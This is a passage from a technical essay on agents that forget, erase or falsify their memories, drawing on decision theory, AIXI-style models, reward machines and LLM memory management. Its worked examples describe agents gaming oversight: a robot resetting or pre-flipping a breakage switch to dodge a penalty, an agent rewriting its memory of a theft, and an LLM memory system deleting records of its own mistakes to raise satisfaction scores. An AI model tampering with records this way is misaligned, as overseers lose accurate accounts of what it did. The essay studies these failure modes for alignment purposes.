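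A commenter replied that mixing people up doesn't change how many of them are ill. Suppose there are three copies, one of them ill, and all three forget. On Turchin's premises, the sick copy has a two-thirds chance of waking up healthy, but each healthy copy has a one-third chance of waking up ill. The expected numbers of cures and new cases are both 2/3, so the net gain is zero. Turchin agreed, but asked whether a sick copy that cared only about itself would still benefit. The commenter said it would, provided that the healthy copies took part. Selfish healthy copies would refuse, so the sick copy benefits only if they forget for some other reason, such as falling asleep.

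Mitra's formulas have the same feature. The probability of resetting and then learning of the disaster is the product of the two expressions above, which equals p, the chance of bad news without any resetting. The random resets in disaster-free branches correspond to Turchin's healthy sleepers. If q is 0, only machines that have received bad news reset their memories, so the probability of disaster after a reset is 1.

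Under the zero-sum reply, "the sick copy wakes up healthy" still describes something that could happen. A case in *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2026) casts doubt on this. Someone makes two copies of an observer called Freya, and one wakes in a blue room while the other wakes in a green one. Both copies then go back to sleep, lose their memories of the rooms and merge into one person. She believes she is the Freya who arrived at the laboratory, but she can't identify herself with only one of the copies. The question of which room she was in has no clear answer without a theory of personal identity, and neither does the question of which world someone will wake up in after losing their memories.

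The online post *Are you more real if you're really forgetful* considers a much smaller loss of memory. Two universes differ by one photon, which someone sees as a tiny red flash and then completely forgets before it has affected any action. The post asks whether that person now exists in more universes than while remembering the flash. Another commenter on *Magic by forgetting* pointed out that this kind of case is much harder to arrange with a disease. Knowing about the disease has already affected the rest of the person's mind, so forgetting the diagnosis alone wouldn't produce the mind of someone who never had it.

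Physics has a stricter kind of erasure that removes every trace of an interaction. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026) explains that this quantum erasure is impossible where a permanent record exists, because it requires complete control over whatever holds the information. Ordinary forgetting is much weaker. Mitra himself says that when a machine dumps its information into the environment, the measured particle stays entangled with the rest of the universe, so a record survives outside the machine.

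Even if all of Turchin's premises were true, forgetting wouldn't help an agent whose utility depends on what happens across all worlds. If an agent killed everyone in one world and then forgot, it might wake up in a world where nobody had died, but forgetting wouldn't reduce the number of worlds where a massacre had happened.

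## Memory as part of the agent and memory as part of the world

An agent can erase its memory only if events can change what it remembers. The standard model of an idealised agent rules this out by placing memory outside the world, where no event can change it. Other models store memory inside the world, like any other record.

In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and its environment are two computing machines connected by a pair of tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape, and the environment writes observations on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't access. The agent's policy takes the whole sequence of past actions and observations as its input. If mₜ is the agent's memory before step t, aₜ its action and oₜ the observation that follows, then

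mₜ₊₁ = mₜ aₜ oₜ.

The agent's memory gains one entry per step and never loses any. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe he exists inside the game.

If the designer gave this agent an action called "erase", taking it would only add another entry to the memory. For an action to erase a memory, two different histories would have to leave the agent with the same memory. Here the memory is the history, so different histories always produce different memories, and the model cannot represent forgetting. The agent can't suspect that it has forgotten something, because all its hypotheses are about which observations follow which actions.

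The alternative is to store the memory in the world. The world has a state sₜ, and one part of that state, M(sₜ), is the agent's memory:

mₜ = M(sₜ), and the agent's choice of aₜ depends only on mₜ.

Anything that alters this part of the world alters the memory, including a blow to the head, tampering by a rival or the agent's own action. This model can describe erasure because an action can leave a thief with the same memory as an honest worker. Hutter's model is the special case in which M(sₜ) always contains the full history and no event can change it.

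### Counterfeit memories

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied what happens to agents like AIXI when the environment can write to their memory. At each step, the environment outputs the entire contents of the agent's memory, which may differ from what was there before. The first agents they consider assume their memory has not been altered and act on whatever it contains.

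Under one definition, a memory is true if it has exactly one entry for each step so far and every later memory begins with those entries unchanged, and counterfeit otherwise. Rewriting an entry therefore makes a memory counterfeit, but a memory with an entry that was false when the environment first wrote it can still count as true if that entry never changes.

The first theorem is that an agent can prove some memories counterfeit. A deterministic agent, which always takes the same action when it has the same memory, can work out from the recorded observations what it would have done at each point. If a recorded action is different, someone has altered the record. For example, an agent whose policy is always to earn would know that a memory of stealing was false.

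The check can't prove that a memory is true. If an agent always earns whatever it sees, a forger can change every observation in its memory without creating an inconsistency. The check also assumes that the agent's policy hasn't changed. Orseau and Ring point out that if the environment could rewrite the agent's code too, the agent's earlier self might have acted differently. They leave open how an agent that acts at random could check its past.

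The theorem also makes it harder for an agent to deceive itself. Suppose a deterministic agent steals a coin and then changes "steal" to "earn" in its memory. Later it works out what it would have done with an empty purse, gets "steal", and concludes that the memory is fake. To avoid this, it would also have to add a false memory of seeing something that would have made it act honestly, such as a guard at the door. If it instead deleted everything from the theft onward, its memory would be consistent, but it would be the same memory that led the agent to steal, so the agent would steal and delete again.

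The second theorem is that the number of undetected alterations can grow in proportion to time. The environment lets the memory grow by N entries, deletes the last half of them, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats. With N = 10, the environment makes about 100 alterations in 1,000 steps, and the agent is left with about 500 entries. Every remaining action is one the agent would have taken given the observations before it, so the check finds nothing wrong.

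In effect, the environment rewinds the agent and tries it on a different continuation. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that rewinding only the environment isn't enough, because the agent would remember the first path and might act differently on the second as a result. An environment that can also shorten the agent's memory avoids this problem, and Orseau and Ring note that the environment may learn more about the agent than the agent can detect.

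An agent with a reliable watch would notice that a memory with 500 entries is too short for 1,000 steps. Orseau and Ring therefore ask which agents an environment can still deceive if the memory must always have the right length. They offer arguments here rather than proofs.

The prediction-seeking agent from the delusion-box study seems easy to deceive. In a deterministic environment it eventually stops making mistakes, and its behaviour becomes predictable. An environment can therefore show it only 0s for long enough, replace its memory with the one it would have had after seeing only 1s, and then switch between the two memories at every step. The reward-seeking agent has a similar weakness, because in some environments it stops exploring and settles into a predictable routine. Encrypting its memory wouldn't reliably protect it, since some environments give the agent no way to write to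 its memory.

The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive. Orseau and Ring conclude that no environment can keep predicting this agent's actions, so none can keep forging memories that are consistent with its policy. If an environment could keep predicting them, a second environment could behave identically except after an action that the agent was never going to take, and the agent would never discover the difference. This contradicts an earlier result by Orseau, which implies that the agent eventually learns to tell such environments apart. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that an environment might still produce a consistent forgery without predicting anything, by applying a mechanical transformation to the real memory. Swapping every 0 and 1 wouldn't work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but other transformations might.

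### When acting at random does better

The third theorem concerns an environment in which every deterministic agent fails. The agent's memory state is always either o₀, which brings a reward of 0, or o₁, which brings a reward of 1.

1. The agent acts, and the environment sets its memory to o₀.
2. The agent acts again. The environment stores this second action, a₂, where the agent can't see it, and sets the memory to o₀ again.
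3. At every later step, the environment compares the agent's new action with a₂. If they match, the memory becomes o₀. If they differ, it becomes o₁.

A deterministic agent chose a₂ when its memory was o₀. At the third step its memory is o₀ again, so it takes the same action and gets no reward. The same thing happens at every later step, so its average reward is 0 however intelligent it is, even if its designer knew exactly how the environment worked. An agent that remembered its actions could choose a different one. The absent-minded driver of decision theory, who can't tell two junctions apart, has a similar reason to randomise.

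An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random sometimes picks one other than a₂ and collects the reward. Orseau and Ring give its average reward as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions. But under the rules they state, the agent gets the reward whenever its action does not match a₂, which happens with probability 1 − 1/|A|. With two actions, both figures are one half. With ten, the average is 0.9, while their formula gives 0.1. The theorem holds either way, since both figures are above 0.

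Very little randomness is needed. Suppose the agent can go left or right. With memory o₀, it goes left 99% of the time, and with memory o₁ it always goes right. Its second action will almost certainly be left. It then keeps going left for no reward until, after about 100 steps on average, it happens to go right. That changes its memory to o₁, so it goes right from then on and gets a reward of 1 at every step. Including the rare cases in which its second action is right, its long-run average reward is about 0.995.

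### An agent that knows its memory may be false

Orseau and Ring then define an agent that takes into account that its memory may change. It doesn't know what it did earlier or even how many steps have passed. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each memory state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility at the start, averaged over possible environments.

The agent needs to know how likely each environment was to produce its present memory in order to judge which one it is probably in. This likelihood depends on the agent's past actions, which it chose while looking ahead to situations like the present one, so the calculation never ends. Orseau and Ring avoid this by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. They also give earlier steps more weight than later ones, so that the total over an unlimited future stays finite.

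Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and finds ten 1s in its memory. One environment copies the agent's actions into its memory, and another adds a 1 at each step whatever the agent does. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions would produce this memory in the copying environment, but all of them would in the other. The memory therefore favours the second environment by 1,024 to 1, before the agent considers how plausible each environment was to begin with. But an agent whose policy was always to choose 1 would have filled its memory with 1s in either environment, and the calculation doesn't account for this. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

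In their formula for this agent, utility at each step depends only on the memory state. If the environment lets the agent write a false memory that has high utility, the agent can raise its utility by doing so, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does with the delusion box. An agent that knows its memory might be false can still have a direct reason to falsify it, unless utility depends on the true history instead.

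Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, reached a similar kind of policy by a different route, while considering a population of robots in an environment that can copy them or delete parts of their memories. She noted that in the standard model, the history is only the remembered history. To allow for agents that don't fully trust their memory, she proposed defining a policy as a function from memory states to actions, π: M → A. A larger set of physical states underlies the memory states, and a map takes each physical state to the viewpoints of the agents it contains.

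Under this proposal, two physical states can contain the same viewpoint. For example, a room with the ashes of a burnt paper roll and a room without them might each contain someone with the same memory of honest work. One physical state can also contain several viewpoints, which a single stored history can't represent. In Kosoy's example, a robot in state 0 becomes a robot in state 1, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. If the first robot starts in state 0, half the robots remember "0, 1, 0" after two steps, but only a third have memories that begin that way after three. No fixed set of probabilities for remembered histories fits both moments, even though no robot has forgotten anything. Kosoy offered the version with memory states as a sketch, and the simpler model she worked out in more detail doesn't include memory wiping.

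Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, make the whole agent part of the world. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well as its memory. At each step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the actual one. No agent that seeks rewards can then do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. They then let the environment carry out the agent's computations too, so that the agent is a pattern of bits on one of the world's tapes. Designers choose the first pattern, but after that the line between agent and environment may blur or disappear.

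In this final version, utility depends on the whole sequence of patterns, including those from before any erasure. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the model seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world. But it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Private notes

A possible compromise between the two places for memory is for the agent to keep private notes that the environment can neither read nor change. Alexander, in *Private memory confers no advantage*, proves that such notes add nothing if the agent already remembers all its observations and actions. For every agent with private notes, there is one without them that produces each possible history with the same probability in every environment. If the environment gives rewards, the two agents also have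 the same expected total reward.

The agent without notes works out what the agent with notes would probably do next, given everything that has happened. If P(h) is the probability that the agent with notes takes the actions in history h when it receives the observations in h, the agent without notes chooses action a with probability

P(h followed by a) / P(h).

Suppose an agent starts by choosing "always earn" or "always steal" at random with equal probability, keeps a private note of its choice, and follows the note from then on. The agent without notes chooses its first action at random. If it earned, it earns again with probability P(earn, earn) / P(earn), which is 1 because both probabilities are one half. It doesn't need the note because its first action gives it the same information.

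Alexander lists several limits. Reconstructing the effect of the notes can take computation that grows exponentially with the length of the history, and notes may make an agent much easier to build. The notes also have to be truly private. He points out that the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is not private, because the outside world can observe or change it. Even his private notes only accumulate, so his model doesn't cover deleting them.

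The proof also excludes environments that can simulate the agent. Alexander and colleagues describe an environment that gives a reward of 1 at the start if the agent would take a certain action after a sequence of events that its policy makes impossible. Two agents that behave identically in every situation they could reach can still earn different rewards in this environment, because they would respond differently to the impossible sequence. An environment that can forge memories doesn't need to simulate the agent to determine its response, because it can write the impossible sequence into the agent's memory and observe the resulting action.

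### A notebook the agent can write in

An agent that has forgotten its history can do much better if it keeps a notebook. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give the example of a cart that has to travel back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, but can't tell in between whether it is carrying anything. The cart can solve this with one bit of external memory, which it sets when it unloads, clears when it loads, and reads to choose its direction. They compare this to writing a grocery list or tying a string around a finger.

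A notebook is a borderline case only if one has to assign it to either the agent or the world. Peshkin and colleagues treat the bits as one component of the agent and the learner that reads them as another. One could equally treat the bits as part of the environment, which would make the cart an agent with no memory that reads its instructions from the world. The cart behaves the same way under either description. For erasure, it matters who can write in the notebook and whether anything else keeps a record of what they change.

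Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) show in *The act of remembering* that an agent with free access to a notebook can fail to learn to use it. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent has to reach a cookie, but an unseen force usually pulls it down when it tries to move up. A button switches the force off, and the agent has one bit of memory to record whether it has pressed the button. Neither of the two learning methods they tested could reliably learn to use this bit. The agent can write "off" before it reaches the button, and its situation then seems much better even though the force is still on.

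Their remedy is a memory that holds the last k observations the agent chose to save. The agent can decide whether to save its current observation, but it can't invent one. This worked better in the cookie task than the free bit did. The agent can still erase observations, because saving a new one pushes out the oldest when the memory is full. If it has room for only one, it can erase an unwelcome observation by saving any other. Preventing that would take a further rule against deletion, which designers might choose for some agents.

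An agent can also store memory in its environment without meaning to. Martin and colleagues tested simulated agents that left a fading trail as they searched a grid for a goal. Agents with 256 adjustable weights per action that could see their own trail collected at least as much reward as agents with more weights and no trail. They received no reward for leaving or following a trail. An agent like this could lose part of its memory by cleaning up its trail or waiting for it to fade.

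### Deciding what to store and delete

Designers of language-model systems now face these choices, because many of these systems keep notes between conversations. According to *Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), most systems manage their notes by fixed rules, such as deleting old entries or ones that don't resemble the current conversation. The paper proposes treating memory management as a series of decisions whose effects may appear only much later.

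In their framework, the state Sₜ includes the current message, a summary of past interactions and information about the stored notes. The system chooses what to read, what to add and what to delete, and rewriting a note counts as a deletion followed by an addition. New information, Wₜ₊₁, then arrives from outside, and the system aims to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ C(Sₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ₊₁).

Here Aₜ is the decision about memory, C measures how much that decision contributes at that step, and γ gives later contributions less weight.

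Suppose keeping a user's instruction loses 2 units of value through storage and clutter, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that deleting it will later cause a mistake that loses 100. Deletion then has an expected loss of 5, so the system should keep the instruction. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 1, and deletion is better by 1. The system may not know which estimate is right, so Sun and colleagues attach a measure of uncertainty to each proposed addition or deletion. A final policy weighs the proposals and can block a deletion whose value is too uncertain, since the system may be unable to undo it. They present a framework but no experiments, and they regard learning these values as a major difficulty because a deletion may not cause an error until a hundred steps later.

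Deletion is an action, so C can penalise it when it happens. Penalising what the deleted note recorded is harder. C depends only on the present state, the present decision and new information, so once the system deletes the last trace of an earlier mistake, C can no longer penalise that mistake. If C also measures user satisfaction, and users are less satisfied when they find a record of a mistake, the system can score higher by deleting the record.

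## Turning a goal about paths into a goal about states

A score that depends only on the present state can still reflect the past if the state contains enough information about it. In an example from *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The robot's position and the cup it is holding don't show whether anyone asked. If the designer adds a variable that records requests, the reward can depend only on the state. Computer scientists call this augmenting the state.

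### A bit for a broken vase

Suppose a robot delivers two parcels a day in a house with a vase in a narrow hallway. Taking the long way round earns a reward of 6 per parcel. Taking the hallway earns 10, but the robot always breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical one (the 10 already accounts for the price of the new vase). The owner wants to subtract a single penalty of 20 at the end of any day when the robot has broken one or more vases.

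By the end of the day, the house looks the same whichever way the robot went, and nobody keeps a running total of its rewards. The owner therefore can't base the charge on the state of the house. She can if she adds one bit, b, which is always either 0 or 1. It starts the day at 0, and at each step its new value is

b′ = 1 if b = 1 or a vase breaks during this step; otherwise b′ = 0.

The charge at the end of the day is 20 × b, which depends only on the enlarged state.

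The robot needs the bit too, because its best route depends on b and it can't tell what b is from the house alone. With b = 0, it does best to go round both times, for a total of 12, since using the hallway twice brings 20 − 20 = 0. But if it breaks the vase by accident on the first trip, the charge is due whatever it does next, so it should use the hallway for the second parcel.

Bacchus and colleagues devised a way to find such variables automatically. The designer writes the condition for a reward as a statement about the past, such as "a vase has broken at some time". This statement is true now exactly when a vase is breaking now or the statement was already true one step ago, so tracking it takes only one true-or-false value. Tracking "someone asked for coffee within the last three steps" takes more than one such value.

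They also define when an enlarged problem is equivalent to the original. Each state in the enlarged problem is an original state with a label attached. If an action leads from one original state to another with some probability, it must lead from any labelled version of the first to exactly one labelled version of the second, with the same probability. The reward for any possible history must equal the reward for the labelled state in which it ends.

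### Where to keep the bit

The owner could keep b in a ledger that the robot can't affect. Or she could install a switch on the hallway wall that flips to 1 when a vase breaks, and read it at the end of the day. Suppose the robot can flip the switch back for a penalty of 1.

| What the robot does | Score with the bit in the ledger | Score with the bit on the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round twice | 12 | 12 |
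| Uses the hallway twice | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the hallway twice, then resets the switch | −1 | 19 |

The robot goes round when it has the ledger, but with the switch it breaks two vases and then resets the switch. It does this because resetting subtracts less than the charge would, and less than the extra 8 it gains by taking the hallway. The switch also violates the last condition that Bacchus and colleagues set, because a history with two broken vases now ends in a state with no charge. The enlarged problem is therefore no longer equivalent to the one the owner had in mind.

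Applying the penalty at the moment of breakage wouldn't stop the robot from tampering with the switch. Suppose the robot loses 20 whenever it breaks a vase while the switch reads 0, and nothing if the switch already reads 1. It then has no reason to reset the switch after a breakage, since that wouldn't recover the 20 and would bring back the penalty for the next vase. But it does have a reason to flip the switch to 1 by hand before it breaks anything, falsely recording a breakage. It loses 1 by doing so, then makes both trips through the hallway without penalty, for a total of 19.

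Researchers usually assume something like the ledger. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), the environment first moves from s to s′, with a probability that depends on the agent's action. A separate automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states, then moves from q to

q′ = η(q, s′).

An action can affect q only through the state it leads to, so the agent can't reset q directly. A monitor outside the environment shows q to the agent and supplies the reward that depends on it. If the agent couldn't observe q, it would face a harder problem with hidden information, which the paper doesn't address. A robot with no memory of its own would face that problem on its second trip if the owner never showed it the ledger.

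This automaton responds to states but not to actions. It would work for the vase if the broken pieces appear in some state along the way, but not for the agent with the purse, because earning a coin and stealing one lead to the same state. To record the theft, the update rule would also have to take the action as an input.

A ledger also depends on the owner's ability to detect breakages. In the mathematics, the update rule responds to the breakage itself. In an actual house, it might respond to a camera, and the robot could cover the lens before using the hallway, so there would be no record to erase. Bowling and colleagues discuss a version of the reward problem in which the designer has preferences over sequences of her own observations, which may include more than the agent observes. If a vase breaks and her observations are the same as if it hadn't, these preferences can't count the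 breakage against the robot.

The robot might also keep its own copy of the bit. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent an internal state that contains its belief about its history, and points out that a designer can start this state at any value. If someone started the robot with b = 1 in a house where nothing had broken, it would use the hallway at once, because its choices depend on its own copy. Its score depends on the ledger, so if the ledger were accurate, the owner would then subtract 20.

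### Tracking more of the past

A *reward machine* extends the bit to longer tasks. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a machine with a finite number of states that changes state when certain events happen and determines the current reward function. In the paper's example, an agent must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any floor decorations.

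1. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up the coffee.
2. If the agent reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends.
3. If the agent breaks a decoration at any point before that, the task ends with no reward.

Arriving at the office brings a reward in u₁ but not in u₀, so the reward isn't Markov if the state is only the agent's position, but adding the machine's state makes it Markov. The machine identifies events from the old state, the action and the new state, so it could also record a theft that leaves the purse looking the same.

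A reward machine with one state can represent any Markov reward, and the vase example needs two states. Reward machines have finitely many states, so none can keep an unlimited count. If the penalty were 1 for the first vase, 2 for the second and so on without end, the machine would need a new state for every vase. With only two trips a day, three states would be enough.

Later work has adapted these machines to random rewards and partial observation. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who has to find equipment before collecting either gold, worth 1, or platinum, worth 1.1. The reward for the same metal can vary by chance, and the original machines can't represent this because they can output only fixed numbers. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) considers agents that observe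 only part of their environment. If a machine is "perfect" for the environment, adding its state to the agent's current observation restores the Markov property, so the agent doesn't have to remember everything it has observed.

Designers would like the enlarged state to be small, so they want histories to share labels where possible. Pitis lets two histories share a label if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of everything the agent might do next. Haskell (2026) sets a stricter condition in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, which covers problems with a fixed number of steps. Each future plan must be exactly as good after one history as after the other, and the two histories must remain equivalent whenever the same next step extends both. Under Haskell's assumptions about preferences, this gives the smallest enlarged state from which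 one can evaluate plans step by step.

The difference affects what the robot can erase. Suppose the owner charges 20 for each broken vase instead of 20 for the day. A robot that has already broken one should be just as careful as a robot that hasn't, so Pitis's rule gives both histories the same label. Haskell's rule gives them different labels, because the history with the breakage is worse by 20 whatever follows. The robot can forget the breakage and still choose well, but anyone who wants to read the whole day's score from the final state needs a record of the breakage.

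### From rewards to utilities and back

A designer who can enlarge the state as much as she likes can choose between step-by-step rewards and a utility for the whole history. Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* shows how to convert one into the other when the agent will take a known number of steps.

Rewards can be converted into a utility by defining the utility of a world as the total reward along the history it contains, R(h₁) + R(h₂) + … + R(hₙ), where hₜ is the history up to step t. This works because each world in this setup contains the agent's full history.

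To convert a utility into rewards, choose any policy as a baseline. Let V(h) be the expected utility if the agent follows the baseline from history h onward. The reward at step t is the change in this number:

R(hₜ) = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁).

When an agent at step t adds up its future rewards, the terms in between cancel, leaving V(hₙ) − V(hₜ). No choices remain at step n, so V(hₙ) is the expected utility of the finished history. V(hₜ) depends only on what has already happened, so the agent can't change it. Maximising future reward and maximising expected utility therefore lead to the same choices.

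The baseline need not be a good policy. Consider only the penalty for a broken vase, which is −20 if one breaks and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is to go round, V is 0 until a vase breaks and −20 afterwards, so the reward is a penalty of 20 for the first breakage. If the baseline is to use the hallway, V starts at −20, because that policy is sure to break the vase, and rises to 0 only when the robot finishes its second trip without a breakage. The reward is then a bonus of 20 at that point. The two totals always differ by 20, so they favour the same behaviour. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the general point that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Rewards get their meaning from the preference they express, and quite different numbers can express the same preference.

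With an endless future, Armstrong can still turn a bounded reward into a utility if later rewards count for less. But turning a utility into rewards can fail. His example is a utility that is 1 if the agent never takes a certain action and 0 if it ever does. If the baseline is sure to take that action eventually, V is 0 after every finite history, so every reward is 0. A reward for never taking the action would have to come after a last step that doesn't exist, so the rewards give the agent no reason to avoid the action.

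A better baseline fixes this example. If the baseline never takes the action, V is 1 until the agent takes it and 0 afterwards, so the reward is a penalty of 1 at that moment. With discounting, the penalty has to be larger the later the agent takes the action. If a reward at step t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ, a penalty that counts as 1 at step 100 has to be about 38,000 before discounting, and the required size has no upper limit. No bounded, discounted reward can represent this utility, because two histories that are identical for long enough have almost the same discounted total, but their utilities still differ by 1 if the agent takes the action in only one of them. Armstrong's theorem for this direction therefore requires a utility that depends less and less on events further in the future. His equivalences also assume an agent that can calculate every expected value exactly.

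### What step-by-step rewards can express

The rewards in these conversions can depend on the whole history, but Markov rewards can't. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered a designer who uses a Markov reward to communicate a task to an agent. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They proved that for each of these types, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward can express the task.

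In one of their examples, Bob moves between two states and has two actions, 1 and 2, in each. Alice accepts a policy only if it takes different actions in the two states. As with the task of always going in the same direction, any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes mixtures of the two optimal. One of these mixtures always takes action 1, which Alice doesn't accept. Adding Bob's last action to the state solves the problem, because Alice can then give a reward of 1 for switching actions and 0 for repeating them.

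Abel and colleagues also give a different kind of example, in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state that Bob never reaches. No reward based on what happens can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that Alice is indifferent between policies that produce the same histories.

Such failures also occur when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The less alike the acceptable policies were, the less often a suitable reward existed. Alice can check in advance with an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. She needs to know Bob's environment, though, because a task can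 have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start instead from their memorylessness condition, which lets an agent ignore its path so far when it ranks what to do next. Together with the standard axioms of expected utility, this condition holds exactly when two numbers for each step are enough to score every history:

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(the rest).

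Here r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. An ordinary sum of rewards needs the stronger condition that m can be 1 at every step.

The owner's single daily charge isn't memoryless if the state describes only the house. The robot should go round before any breakage and use the hallway after one, but a positive multiplier can only change the size of the difference between two futures, not which one is better. With b in the state, the preference no longer reverses within a single state, because the two situations are now different states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past for goals of this kind.

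Bowling and colleagues give a related condition for a Markov reward to be enough. They begin with the four standard axioms. The agent can compare any two options, and its preferences don't run in a circle. Mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. And if one option lies between two others in value, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. To these they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two futures A and B,

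u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

The multiplier γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. A Markov reward with such a multiplier can represent the agent's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. Alice's task violates the fifth axiom because Bob's action in one state reverses which action she wants in the other.

Unlike m, γ can be 0. In the purse example, with the number of coins as the state, a variable multiplier therefore lets Markov rewards represent the goal on which any theft makes the whole path worthless. An ordinary sum of Markov rewards can't represent that goal. Suppose earning the second coin brings a reward of 2 and every other step brings 0. Suppose also that stealing the first coin multiplies all later rewards by 0, while earning it multiplies them by 1. An agent that earns both coins gets 2. One that steals the first and earns the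 second gets 0 × 2 = 0, and one that steals the second also gets 0, since neither of its steps brings a reward.

Someone still has to keep track of the history, because the worth of a later reward depends on the product of all the γs so far. In this example the product is 1 if the first coin was earned honestly and 0 if it wasn't, so it is a single bit, like the one in the owner's ledger. In the version where a designer supplies the rewards, Bowling and colleagues have her apply the multipliers before she hands the rewards over, so she keeps the product herself. If she stored it where the agent could change it, the agent could steal the first coin, reset the product to 1 and collect the full 2 for earning the second.

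Some goals require a number instead of a bit. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives either 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. If its goal penalises variation in the total heavily enough, it should choose the number it didn't receive, so it has to remember what it got. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and others on "stock-augmented" decisions, in which the state includes a running total. An agent can then pursue goals such as keeping the total within a range. If the agent can alter the stored total, it can make that total appear within range without having kept the real one there.

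### Two versions of New York

Enlarging the state also creates new pairs of states for an agent to compare. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No single ranking of the cities fits both preferences. The conflict disappears if New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia are separate states. Wentworth's general method is to keep splitting states this way until the agent's preferences between them no longer depend on the route.

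He adds that the traveller cannot have a preference between the two New Yorks, because there is no way to get from one to the other. That follows if a preference is a willingness to move, which is how he treats preferences in this argument, but it is too strong on a broader view of preference. Someone can be glad to have come through Washington even though they can't change their route now, and Haskell's theory explicitly compares the same plan after different histories, such as a traumatic one and an elating one. Still, no choice of where to travel next would reveal such a preference.

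Suppose the only trace of the route is the traveller's own memory, and the traveller can rewrite it. The two New Yorks then differ only in that memory, so the traveller can get from one to the other by rewriting it. This link was missing before, and the traveller now has to choose whether to use it.

The preferences between cities don't determine that choice. Suppose the fare to Boston is 3 and rewriting the memory costs 1. Here are two sets of values for the traveller:

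| Memory of the route | New York, first set | Boston, first set | New York, second set | Boston, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Washington | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| From Philadelphia | 5 | 10 | 11 | 16 |

The second set adds 6 to both values in the bottom row. As long as memories are fixed, the traveller acts the same way under both sets, staying in New York after Washington and paying the fare to Boston after Philadelphia.

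Once the traveller can rewrite its memory, the two sets lead to different behaviour. Under the first set, a traveller from Philadelphia gets 7 by going on to Boston but 9 by staying in New York with a false memory of Washington. Under the second set, that traveller gets 13 by going to Boston and gains nothing from a false memory. The traveller from Washington now gains by rewriting, because staying in New York is worth 10, while adopting a memory of Philadelphia and then going to Boston is worth 16 − 1 − 3 = 12. The traveller could also leave the two New Yorks unranked and keep whatever memory it has, as Wentworth's agents do when they lack a preference.

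Rewriting the memory provides the missing link only if the label describes what the traveller remembers. If it describes the actual route, rewriting leads to a state in which the traveller reached New York from Philadelphia but remembers coming from Washington. Under the first set of values, that state is worth 5, the same as before the rewriting. The traveller, now believing the false memory, would stay in New York and end up with 4 once the loss from rewriting is subtracted, when going to Boston would have brought 7.

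## When an agent gains by forgetting

The traveller who rewrites its memory of the route has a goal that depends on what it remembers, but many goals don't depend on memory. An agent that only wants coins, for example, uses memory only to make better choices, and a well-known theorem seems to rule out any gain from forgetting for such an agent.

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that appeared sixty years after his death, had already proved that free knowledge pays on average. Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts, and before choosing it can learn the answer to some question for free. Let P(e) be the probability of answer e, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a given that answer. Good proved that

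Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a).

On the left, the agent hears the answer and picks the best act for it. On the right, it picks at once. The proof takes the act that is best without the answer and calls it a*. Whatever the answer is, a* is worth at most as much as the best act for that answer:

EU(a* | e) ≤ maxₐ EU(a | e).

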